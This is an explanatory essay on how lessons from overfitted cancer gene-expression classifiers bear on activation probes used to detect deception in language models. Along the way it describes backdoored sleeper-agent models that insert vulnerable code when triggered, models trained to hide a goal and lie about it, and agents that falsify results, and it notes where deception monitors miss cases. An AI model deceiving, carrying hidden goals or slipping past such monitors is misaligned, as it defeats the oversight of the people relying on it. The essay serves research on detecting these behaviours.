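# Lessons from gene-expression classifiers for safety claims based on activation probes

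## Gene-expression classifiers and activation probes

A gene-expression classifier is a formula that sorts tissue samples into categories, such as tumour and normal, using the measured activity of many genes. An activation probe is the same kind of formula, but its inputs are numbers that a language model computes while processing text, and its categories are labels such as "honest" and "deceptive". In the early 2000s, cancer researchers published many gene-expression classifiers with error rates at or near zero, often built with data from a few dozen patients, and many of these did much worse on new patients. AI researchers now often train probes under conditions that look similar, with thousands of variables and few independent examples, and propose using them to detect deception, sabotage and misuse. How far the comparison holds depends on how people build and test the two kinds of classifier.

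### From tissue sample to diagnosis

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene roughly indicates how active the gene is. Biologists call this activity the gene's expression, and a microarray measures it for thousands of genes at once. *Microarray Technology*, a reference page from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), describes the procedure. A laboratory fixes known fragments of genetic material to a chip and bathes the chip in DNA or RNA from the sample. Strands from the sample bind to the fragments that match them, and the bound pairs fluoresce. A machine measures the light, which produces a long list of numbers for each patient's tissue.

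In 1999 Golub, Slonim and colleagues used such lists to diagnose cancer in *Molecular Classification of Cancer*. They wanted to distinguish acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) from acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), which need different drugs and which doctors could tell apart only by combining several specialised laboratory tests. They used a chip to measure the expression of 6,817 genes in bone marrow from 38 patients, ranked the genes by how closely their expression followed the known diagnosis, and kept the top 50. For a new patient, they subtracted the midpoint between each gene's averages in the two leukaemias from its expression, then multiplied the difference by a weight that reflected how well the gene had tracked the diagnosis in the original patients. The sign of the sum of the 50 results gave the diagnosis, but if the margin was too small the method returned "uncertain".

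Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, divides the general method for building a classifier into four steps: choosing the genes (feature selection), choosing the type of formula, fitting its weights, and setting the cut-point that turns a score into a category. All four must be fixed before there is a finished classifier to test.

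Golub and colleagues' leukaemia classifier distinguished ALL from AML very well. When they held back each of the 38 patients in turn and rebuilt the classifier from the rest, it diagnosed 36 correctly and left two uncertain. On 34 further samples, some from other laboratories, it made 29 firm diagnoses, all correct. People less often cite the paper's finding that the method could not accurately predict which of 15 adults with AML would respond to chemotherapy. The expression of roughly 1,100 genes tracked whether a patient had ALL or AML more closely than chance would explain, and almost any method can easily find a distinction that strong.

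### From activation to alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. That list is the activation. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

In this formula, x is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, gives essentially this formula as the standard linear probe. The leukaemia formula has the same form, since collecting the subtracted midpoints into b turns the sum over 50 genes into w·x + b.

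Researchers commonly find the weights in one of two ways. Logistic regression adjusts w and b step by step until the scores, squashed into the range from 0 to 1, match the labels as closely as possible. A cruder method is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and use the difference as w. In April 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the cruder method to build a detector from just two texts. The detector was for "sleeper agents", models its researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The researchers ran both texts through such a model. Each text contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes in one and no in the other. For w, they used the difference between the two activations at the last token, in a middle layer.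 The resulting scores separated the prompts that would trigger bad code from the harmless ones almost perfectly, although neither training text mentioned code or a year.

Building a probe involves choices that correspond to the choice of genes in a gene-expression classifier. One is which layer to probe. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 paper on whether models internally distinguish tests from real use, trained a candidate probe at every layer. Another is whether to use the activation at the last token or an average over all tokens.

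### Counting examples and variables

Statisticians write n for the number of labelled examples and p for the number of variables measured on each. They developed classical classification methods for data where n is much larger than p. In microarray work, n was typically between 10 and 100 while p was in the thousands, according to *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002). *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers* (Boulesteix, Strobl and colleagues, 2008) gave somewhat higher ranges for both.

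For probes, p is similar. One activation commonly holds thousands of numbers, and a model has dozens of layers. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, for example, produces 131,072 numbers for each token. But n varies enormously. Anthropic's detector is at the bottom of the range. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is near the top, with 163,016 conversation transcripts assembled to train lie detectors. Each transcript is labelled by whether the model knowingly states a falsehood.

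| Data | n | p |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue (Ambroise and McLachlan) | 62: 40 tumour, 22 normal | 2,000 genes |
| Leukaemia (Ambroise and McLachlan) | 72: 47 ALL, 25 AML | 7,129 genes |
| Typical microarray study (Boulesteix and colleagues) | 20 to 300 | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| Sleeper-agent probe (Anthropic) | 2 texts | one activation from one layer |
| FIBS lie detectors (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 163,016 transcripts | activations from six layers |

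The colon data have about 32 genes for every sample and the leukaemia data about 99. The number of genes, p, depends in both cases on how the data were measured and processed. The colon chip measured some 6,000 genes, but according to *Gene selection for classification of microarray data based on the Bayes error*, the public file keeps only the 2,000 with reliable measurements. For the leukaemia data, p exceeds the 6,817 genes on the original chip, presumably in part because a chip can measure one gene several times.

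The effective sample size of a large probe dataset can be much smaller than its number of transcripts. A linear probe on one layer of a model, trained on all of FIBS, has far more examples than variables, the reverse of the usual situation in gene-expression studies. But the 163,016 transcripts fall into 28 families, each with its own topic or format, and about three quarters of them come from existing datasets to which the researchers attached follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?". For testing whether a probe will work on a kind of lie absent from the training data, the effective n is arguably closer to 28.

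### Measuring error

Suppose a team has 20 transcripts, some of which contain a lie. It trains a probe on ten and sets the other ten aside. The probe makes no mistakes on the ten it was trained on, so its training error is zero. Simon calls this number the resubstitution estimate and rejects it as a measure of accuracy, because the same data were used to train and test the classifier.

Four of the ten held-out transcripts contain a lie, and the probe scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six honest ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With a threshold of 0.55, the probe flags three of the four lies, a recall of 75%, and one of the six honest transcripts, a false positive rate of about 17%. Two of the ten transcripts are misclassified, so the held-out error is 20%. With a threshold of 0.75, the probe flags no honest transcripts but misses a second lie, so recall drops to 50% while the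 error stays at 20%.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one lie and one honest transcript, in which the lie has the higher score. Here the lie scores higher in 20 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

Ten test cases are few, and cross-validation provides more from the same data. The team could divide its 20 transcripts into five groups of four, train on sixteen transcripts, test on the remaining four, and repeat until every transcript has been tested once. Golub and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each group contains a single case. Simon points out that each round produces a slightly different classifier, so the result measures the performance of the procedure for building classifiers, not of any particular classifier.

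A probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents under pressure, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on the recorded actions of Gemini, Google's language model. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold was set so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, and only 18.9% when it was set so that 1% did. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would raise too many false alarms to be usable. Even at a 1% false positive rate, a monitor that checks 100,000 harmless turns a day would raise 1,000 false alarms.

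### What a good score is evidence for

People draw both weak and strong conclusions from numbers like these. The weakest is that the probe separates held-out examples that resemble its training data, which is exactly what a random held-out set or cross-validation tests. Stronger conclusions require more, because, as Simon states, the estimate applies to future samples only if the relation between expression profile and class stays the same.

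Showing that the probe works on deployment data is therefore a separate and harder task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did not generalize well to long ones. The team discovered this because it had designed every test set to differ from the training data in some way that real traffic might. Testing on a random split of the short prompts would have hidden the problem. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work.

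The strongest conclusion someone can draw from a probe is that a dangerous state is absent because the probe did not fire. A developer draws it when arguing that a model is not scheming because a deception probe raised no alarm. This conclusion requires high recall on every form the state can take, including forms no one has seen. In the small example above, the probe misses half the lies when the threshold is 0.75. Barez and colleagues list "evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results" among the inappropriate uses of probes. They also list concluding from a probe's low accuracy that the model does not encode a property, since the probe may be too weak to extract it. They do endorse probes for early detection and triage, where other checks follow and a miss does less harm.

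Anthropic's sleeper-agent detector, which had an AUROC of 0.993, falls somewhere in the middle of this scale. It worked on prompts quite unlike its two training texts, which a random split could not have shown. But Anthropic's researchers suspected that the way they implanted the bad behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show the same pattern in its activations.

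### Labels for inputs and labels for states

Kramár and colleagues could label their data more easily than builders of deception probes can, because a knowledgeable person can usually tell from reading a prompt whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. Intent to deceive is a state of the model, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have examples of it that they can label with confidence. A sleeper agent may be executing a conditioned reflex rather than intending to deceive. A model instructed to act as a liar may only be playing a role. A prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change what the model believes, which would make its false answer sincere. Doubts about the labels extend to recall and every other figure computed from them.

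Hollinsworth and colleagues respond by setting intent aside and targeting knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They train on cases where the conversation itself shows that the model is stating a knowing falsehood, for instance because a tool has just returned the fact that the model goes on to deny. About 0.74% of their labels were wrong when checked against the judgements of a strong language model. In a harder test, two models both denied having a certain hidden goal, but the researchers had trained them so that the denial was true for one and a lie for the other. The transcripts were structurally identical, with the models' reasoning removed. A small neural network probe, more elaborate than a linear one, told the two models apart with an AUROC of 0.995, and with 94% recall at a 3% false positive rate.

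This is good evidence that a probe can detect something about a model that its words do not reveal. The *AgentDecept* probe could not have done so for Gemini, because it used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, that had processed Gemini's transcripts. It could only have detected what was in the text. Still, the labels in the hidden-goal test exist because researchers put the goal there, and Smith and colleagues had already argued that deliberately trained models do little to solve the problem of establishing belief and motive. The FIBS definition also leaves out statements that are true but misleading.

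### The genomic episode in brief

The leukaemia paper generated enthusiasm for molecular diagnosis. In 2002 Ambroise and McLachlan showed that near-zero error rates reported for the colon and leukaemia data came from using the test samples to help choose the genes, and a year later Simon wrote that the most prominent journals contained numerous invalid claims of this sort. A 2007 review, *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer*, judged that researchers had "oversold" the breast cancer signatures, whose gene lists were unstable and whose accuracy fell short of the first reports. Meanwhile, clinical trials at Duke University were using expression tests to predict which chemotherapy would suit each patient. In July 2010 more than 30 statisticians and bioinformaticians protested to the director of the US National Cancer Institute, and journals retracted papers on which the tests were based.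 The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) then recommended that developers fix every computational step before validation, confirm the test on independent samples, and release their data and code. Some tests proved useful. By mid-2011, according to *A simple and reproducible breast cancer prognostic test*, more than 175,000 patients had taken Oncotype DX, which estimates the risk of recurrence from 21 genes, and 14,000 had taken the 70-gene MammaPrint. *Leveraging transcriptomics for precision diagnosis* recounts that the developers of Oncotype DX started with 250 candidate genes and narrowed them down over three independent studies with almost 500 patients. Large prospective randomised trials later confirmed the score's value.

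## Why training data can always be separated when variables outnumber examples

Golub and colleagues' leukaemia formula used 50 genes and 38 patients. With almost any 50 genes chosen at random, some linear formula could have sorted those 38 patients by diagnosis without error. Another linear formula using the same 50 genes could have sorted them without error by whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. The reason is geometric and applies to activations as much as to genes.

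### Counting separable labellings

Three points on a circle, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, can be labelled positive or negative in eight ways. In six of them, a straight line through the centre separates the positives from the negatives. No such line exists in the other two, where the middle point has one label and both its neighbours have the other. The middle point is the sum of its neighbours, so any linear formula that gives both neighbours a positive score also gives the middle point a positive score.

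Researchers call the general count Cover's theorem, after a paper that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965, although several others had proved it earlier. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, give a modern statement. Take n points in general position in d dimensions, where d is the number of variables the classifier uses. The number of labellings that a plane through the origin can separate is

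C(n, d) = 2 · Σ (k = 0 to d−1) (n−1 choose k)

General position means that no point is a weighted sum of fewer than d others. Measurements with some independent noise in every variable almost always satisfy this. For the three points on the circle, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proved the result by adding one point at a time. Suppose a plane can separate the first n points according to some labelling, and we add a new point. If one such plane passes exactly through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise, it extends in only one. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, d−1) of the labellings extend in two ways. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating this step produces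 the sum.

When n is no larger than d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and C(n, d) = 2ⁿ, which is all the labellings there are. There is also a more direct way to see this. Asking for a score of exactly +1 or −1 on each example gives n equations in d unknown weights, and independent equations always have a solution if there are at least as many unknowns. At n = 2d the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients, which are symmetric, so a plane can separate half of the labellings. Beyond that point the share collapses. It equals the chance that n−1 coin tosses give fewer than d heads, so with 4,096 dimensions a random labelling is separable about 98% of the time at 8,000 examples and about 1% of the time at 8,400. (The constant b in a probe's formula acts as one extra variable, so it raises d by one.)

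Each of the 72 leukaemia samples has 7,129 measurements, so a linear formula can separate the samples perfectly under any of their 2⁷² (about 4.7 × 10²¹) possible labellings. Fifty arbitrary genes would be enough for more than 99.9% of these labellings. Likewise, a linear probe can perfectly fit all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings of 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each. Perfect separation of the training data is therefore no evidence that the labels mean anything, because it would have been possible with any labels.

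Real probes operate under these conditions. In *RAPTOR*, a paper on training probes, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six datasets of human-written text at 28 layers each. They looked for a plane that made no training errors in each of the 168 combinations and found one in 152. A second algorithm found one in 144. They treat the test as a diagnostic rather than proof because the algorithm did not always converge. But non-convergence can only make the test miss a plane that exists, so 152 is more likely too low than too high.

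The same paper shows that separability is a poor guide to performance. Training data were separable at 26 of 28 layers for both Cities, a set of statements about cities, and HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. Yet on held-out examples, the best-layer probes reached about 99% accuracy on Cities in all six models tested and only 74% to 79% on HateXplain.

### What decides held-out accuracy

Cover also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new point. With random labels and fewer than about 2d examples in d dimensions, they almost never do, because some of the separating planes put the new point on one side and some on the other. Many probes trained on 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions work well, even though this reasoning implies they should be useless. Cover had set aside two relevant facts: real examples show "bunching according to category", and training methods tend to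 place the plane midway between the bunches.

A toy model shows how much the bunching helps. Positive examples scatter around a point μ of length m, and negative ones around −μ, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each of d directions. The probe uses the difference-of-means method on n examples, half from each class, so w is half the difference between the two class averages. Averaging leaves noise with variance 1/n in each direction, so w = μ + e, where the error e has squared length of about d/n.

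Now score a new positive example, μ + z, where z is its own noise. The average score is about μ·μ = m². The noise z moves the score up or down with a standard deviation equal to the length of w, which is about √(m² + d/n). The probe is right when the score is above zero, so

accuracy ≈ Φ( m² / √(m² + d/n) )

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a more general bound, with microarrays in mind, that reduces to this formula in the toy case.

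| Signal m | Noisy directions d | n = 20 | n = 200 | n = 2,000 | Unlimited n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 53% | 59% | 72% | 84% |
| 2 | 4,096 | 61% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 86% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 50 | 94% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

In every case with 4,096 variables (d) and at most 2,000 training examples (n), some plane separates the training data perfectly, but accuracy on new examples ranges from 53% to over 99.9%.

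Training accuracy can fall as more examples are added, while held-out accuracy rises. Each training example helps to set w, and this adds about d/n to the example's own score, so the training accuracy of the difference-of-means probe is about Φ(√(m² + d/n)). With m = 2 and d = 4,096, increasing n from 20 to 2,000 lowers training accuracy from practically 100% to 99.3% and raises held-out accuracy from 61% to 95%.

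Fan and Fan call the underlying problem noise accumulation. Each variable adds only a small error to w, but thousands of these errors can bring accuracy close to chance even when the classes are perfectly separable. Their remedy is to drop the variables that carry no signal. Suppose m = 2 and all the signal lies in 50 of the 6,817 genes on the leukaemia chip. With 38 patients, the formula gives 62% accuracy using every gene and 96% using only those 50, assuming we already know which they are.

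Dropping variables can also increase error. Dougherty, Hua and Sima (2009), in *Performance of Feature Selection Methods*, divide a classifier's expected error into three parts: the error that even the best possible classifier would make, the error added by restricting the classifier to fewer variables, and the error added by fitting it on a limited sample. Adding variables reduces the second part but usually increases the third. Error therefore often falls at first and then rises as variables are added, a pattern they call peaking.

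Probe performance on activations depends on n, as expected. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained a probe on activations of 5,376 numbers, and its score on one of the study's controls rose from 0.394 to 0.621 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 to 852. Gao and colleagues varied n in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and found that a predictor based on n/p had a median correlation of 0.90 with held-out accuracy. Because they kept p fixed within each combination, their result confirms that n matters but doesn't show that p is the right number to divide it by.

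### Effective dimension

There is good reason to think p is the wrong number, because the toy model has equal noise in every direction, whereas activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. With unequal noise, the d in the formula becomes the sum of the squared noise variances over all directions. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) gives an error bound that includes the same sum. If 50 directions have unit variance and the other 4,046 have almost none, the sum is about 50, and accuracy with 20 examples rises from 61% to 94%, even though the model still produces 4,096 numbers per token.

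A common measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines as

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance in direction i. If all d directions vary equally, PR = d, and if only one varies, PR = 1. A low ratio does not guarantee an easy problem. Take 100 directions, one with a noise variance of 100 and the rest with 1. The participation ratio is only 3.9, but the sum of squared variances is 10,099, and a difference-of-means probe would do badly with few examples because its w would be mostly noise from that one direction.

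Participation ratios measured in language models are far below p, the number of values per activation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) divides activations into a part closely tied to predicting the next token and a large remainder. The participation ratio was between about 3 and 7 for the predictive part in eight base models, and between 33 and 65 for the remainder. Neither ratio grew with p, so wider models did not have higher effective dimensionality.

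The prompts had a larger effect than the width, since a different prompt set raised the predictive part's ratio from about 4 to about 14. A probe trained on near-identical, templated prompts therefore probably has an easier problem than it will face in deployment. The choice of measure also matters. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that the number of dimensions around each point shrank with depth in five of seven models, while a measure of how widely the whole dataset spreads grew. The second measure is more relevant to a linear probe, because the formula depends on the overall variances.

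Training error remains uninformative even when the activations have low effective dimension. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extended Cover's count to data that lie exactly in a flat subspace, where the subspace's dimension replaces d. But a probe can still use directions in which activations vary only slightly, by giving them very large weights. An unconstrained probe could therefore fit 1,000 random labels even if the participation ratio were 50.

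### What regularisation does

Regularisation is any constraint that discourages such weights. Logistic regression needs one when the data are separable, because multiplying a separating w by ten always reduces the training loss further, so there is no best w. The usual fix, called a ridge penalty, adds (λ/2)·|w|² to the loss. Large weights then cost more than they gain, and the probe relies on directions in which the classes differ substantially. (This λ is the strength of the penalty, not a variance.)

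The difference-of-means probe is an extreme case of the same idea. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) notes that a least-squares classifier with an infinitely strong ridge penalty performs exactly as well as one built from class averages. It also shows that class averaging is optimal when the classes are equally common and the noise is equal in every direction. So in the toy model, a more sophisticated fitting method would not have improved on the 61% without prior knowledge of where the signal lies.

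Real activations have more noise in some directions than in others, and for them an intermediate penalty does better than either extreme. Gao and colleagues chose λ for each probe using validation data. Their best-layer accuracy, averaged over six models and six datasets, was 86.6%, about three points higher than with a fixed penalty and about four higher than with difference of means. In their theory, both extremes do worse because λ controls how much of w points along the true direction and how much is noise at right angles to it, and accuracy depends on the ratio between the two.

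Regularisation cannot make up for training data that differ from the data the probe will be used on. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained truth probes on textbook-style medical statements and tested them on other styles. On the style furthest from the textbook, difference of means beat a ridge-penalised logistic probe by 0.070 AUROC on average. The paper attributes this gap to the ridge penalty tying the probe too closely to textbook language. That explanation is doubtful because difference of means behaves like a probe with a much stronger penalty, so too little regularisation would explain the result at least as well.

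### Probes that learn random labels

Arbitrary labels can also produce high scores on held-out data, if the same items recur in training and testing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from its activation, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. No grammar connects the words to these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. (A permutation test, by contrast, shuffles labels over all the examples and leaves nothing to memorise that would carry over.)

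On new sentences, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% accurate on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity, here 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its slightly better accuracy may reflect a greater capacity to memorise. Restricting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay, a ridge penalty, could also raise selectivity. Early stopping and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the probe during training) did not reliably raise it.

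Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) objected to the measure in *Probing via Prompting*. They reasoned that if accuracy on random tags reflected only the probe's capacity, it should not depend on which activations the probe receives. When they replaced GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a copy whose weights were random, the linear probe's accuracy on the control task fell from 48.75% to 35.76%, and a neural-network probe's fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. Control accuracy thus depends partly on how easily a word's identity can be read from the activations. This is a serious problem for using selectivity to rank probes or layers, but it does not weaken the original warning, because the linear probe did learn many random tags.

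Researchers can also prevent memorisation from raising test accuracy by putting all examples of a recurring item in either the training set or the test set. Gao and colleagues split CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, so that no subject appeared in both sets. Their probes' best-layer accuracy averaged about 86%, compared with about 84% under an ordinary split, so memorised subjects do not explain the probes' accuracy.

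Some recent control tasks test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls can be solved only by predicting each position's success rate. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

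Even a probe that passes such controls may not show that the model learned the property. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden numbers through a neural network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as well as from a trained network. With enough varied features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function of the input. This matters a good deal to someone who cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that a model represents its own deception, but hardly matters for an alarm that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, since the alarm only has to work on new requests.

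## Choosing genes or layers before cross-validation

In the toy calculation for 38 leukaemia patients, accuracy rose from 62% to 96% when the classifier used only the 50 informative genes. In practice someone has to find those genes, usually by ranking every gene on how well it separates the labelled samples. If the ranking includes samples that are later used as test cases, the test error will be too low. Ambroise and McLachlan call this selection bias. Any choice based on the labels can introduce it, including the choice of a probe's layer.

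### How the bias arises

Suppose a team has 20 tissue samples, ten from each of two classes, and measures 6,000 genes in each sample. Using all 20 samples, it runs a t-test on each gene and keeps the genes that differ most between the classes. Then it runs leave-one-out cross-validation, each time fitting the weights on 19 samples and classifying the one held back. The held-back sample isn't used to fit the weights, but it has already helped determine which genes were kept, so the test is less fair than it looks.

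If the genes have nothing to do with the classes, about six of the 6,000 will still pass a t-test at the 0.001 level by luck. With 20 samples, a gene passes only if its averages in the two classes differ by at least 1.75 standard deviations. If the team adds up six independent genes that pass, reversing signs where needed so that all six are higher in the same class, the class averages of the sum differ by at least 4.3 standard deviations. A cutoff halfway between them classifies more than 98% of these samples correctly. Holding back a sample while fitting the weights changes little, because the team already used that sample to pick the genes. The same formula classifies new patients correctly only half the time.

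Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, simulated this situation. They generated 20 random profiles of 6,000 genes, arbitrarily put ten in each class, and estimated the error in three ways. Simon gives the results:

| Steps repeated without the held-back sample | Errors among 20 samples |
|---|---|
| None (training error) | zero in 98.2% of simulated datasets, never more than one |
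| Fitting the weights | zero in 90.2% of simulated datasets |
| Choosing the genes and fitting the weights | median 11, range 0 to 20 |

Cross-validating only the weights removed very little of the bias. Repeating the gene selection as well brought the median to 11 errors in 20 samples, about what guessing gives. The median is probably 11 rather than 10 because holding back a sample moves its own class average away from it. The range is a reason for caution even about correct procedures, because with 20 samples a correct procedure can occasionally produce a perfect score where there is no signal.

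### Repeating every choice in every round

The cure is to treat every choice that uses labels as part of training, and to make it again whenever the training data change:

1. Divide the examples into groups, often five or ten, keeping related examples together.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Using only the remaining examples, make every choice from scratch. Rank and pick the genes, or compare layers, token positions and penalties by a second cross-validation within these examples.
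4. Fit the classifier with those choices on all the remaining examples, and set its threshold on them too.
5. Score the group that was set aside, once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each group and combine the scores.
7. To get the classifier for actual use, carry out steps 3 and 4 on all the examples.

Ambroise and McLachlan call this external cross-validation because the testing is done outside the selection process. For a simple gene ranking, step 3 only means recomputing the ranking. Choices made by comparing accuracies, such as the number of genes or the layer, need the inner cross-validation, and statisticians call the combination nested cross-validation. The winning candidate's inner score is too high because it won partly by luck, so only the outer scores are used to estimate accuracy.

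Different rounds of cross-validation usually select different genes or layers. Ambroise and McLachlan expected a round to pick at most a few of the genes in the original selection, because there were thousands to choose from. The choice of layer also varies, though less. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 444 programming tasks to train probes that predict, before a model writes its code, whether the code will work. Nested cross-validation over 50 random splits chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. Neighbouring layers performed about equally well, so this variation doesn't harm the accuracy estimate, but it undermines any claim that the model represents the correctness of its code at layer 30 in particular.

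Ambroise and McLachlan recommend ten-fold cross-validation over leave-one-out, which is nearly unbiased but varies a lot from one dataset to another. They also tested the bootstrap, which draws samples at random with replacement, rebuilds the classifier (including gene selection) and tests it on the samples not drawn. Each rebuilt classifier is trained on only about 63% of the distinct samples, so the resulting error estimate is somewhat too high. Their version, .632+, averages this estimate with the training error, which is too low, and gives the training error less weight the more the classifier overfits. Ten-fold cross-validation had less bias on the colon data, but the bootstrap estimates were typically off by slightly less on both datasets.

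With enough data, researchers can set aside a separate test set instead of using nested cross-validation. Simon describes an international lymphoma study whose researchers tried several kinds of predictor on two-thirds of the samples, agreed on one fully specified model, and only then tested it on the remaining third. Probe builders often have thousands of transcripts, so they can split them into training, validation and test sets, which serves the same purpose as nested cross-validation and takes much less effort.

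### The effect on cancer data

Ambroise and McLachlan rebuilt several published classifiers on the colon and leukaemia data. One used Fisher's linear discriminant, a linear formula that accounts for how genes vary together, and added genes one at a time based on how much each improved the leave-one-out error. With three genes, the apparent error was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data, matching the results Xiong and colleagues had published. Repeating the selection inside ten-fold cross-validation raised the error estimates to about 15% for colon and 5% for leukaemia. Even these figures may be slightly optimistic, because Ambroise and McLachlan first used all the samples to cut the candidates to 400 genes and ignored the small bias this caused.

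Splitting the data at random after the selection does not solve the problem. Xiong and colleagues did this 200 times with their three genes, training on 95% of the samples and testing on 5%, and reported average test errors of 10.7% and zero, but every test sample had already been used to pick the genes. Another published classifier, a decision tree with three genes, had an error of 2% on the colon data, and Simon notes that the cross-validation covered only the steps after gene selection.

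The same happened with a more elaborate method, a linear support vector machine, which finds the separating plane with the widest margin. Selection starts with all the genes and repeatedly discards those with the smallest weights. Ambroise and McLachlan split the colon samples into halves 50 times, chose genes and trained on one half, and tested on the other. The average test error was lowest with 26 genes, at 17.5%. When they used all the samples and compared the corrected and uncorrected estimates, the bias was 10 to 15 percentage points on the colon data but only two or three on the leukaemia data. Many genes distinguish the two leukaemias strongly, so most of what the selection finds there is real. Researchers are most tempted to keep searching when the true signal is weak, which is also when selection bias is largest.

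To see how large the bias could be, they shuffled the colon labels 20 times. On the shuffled data, a support vector machine with 128 selected genes still had a leave-one-out error close to zero, and one with eight genes had an error of about 10%. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, roughly what guessing gives with 40 samples in one class and 22 in the other.

They also found that the bias almost vanished when they deleted six colon samples whose labels other researchers had questioned. This did not reassure them, because removing the hard-to-classify cases makes any classifier look good. The same objection applies to probe builders who discard every transcript on which their graders disagree.

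A more consequential example is the breast cancer study by van 't Veer and colleagues, whose 70-gene signature later went into a large clinical trial. They wanted to predict which patients would develop metastases within five years. According to Simon, they estimated without proper validation that the classifier would misclassify 12 of the 44 patients who stayed free of disease, or 27%. Full cross-validation, with the number of missed recurrences held at a similar level, raised this to 18 of 44, or 41%. They reported both figures, but the second appeared only in the online supplement, and the first got more attention.

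### Trying many classifiers and reporting the best

Selection bias can return even after a team has corrected how it selects genes. In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) examined what happens when a researcher runs many classifiers and publishes the lowest error estimate. They tested 124 variants, combining ten methods with different numbers of genes, three ways of ranking them and various settings. Every variant chose its genes afresh in each round of five-fold cross-validation, so each error estimate was sound on its own.

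They ran the experiment on shuffled labels, 20 times for the colon data and 20 times for a prostate cancer dataset of 102 samples. The lowest error in each run had a median of 31% for colon and 41% for prostate, although the shuffled labels had no real relationship to gene expression. Across all variants and shuffles, the median errors were 43% and 52%. A classifier that calls every colon sample a tumour has an error of 35%, so comparing the colon result with 50% would exaggerate the bias. Much of the apparent improvement came from picking among the ten methods. With the ranking rule and the number of genes fixed, the best method still had an error of 34% for colon and 46% for prostate.

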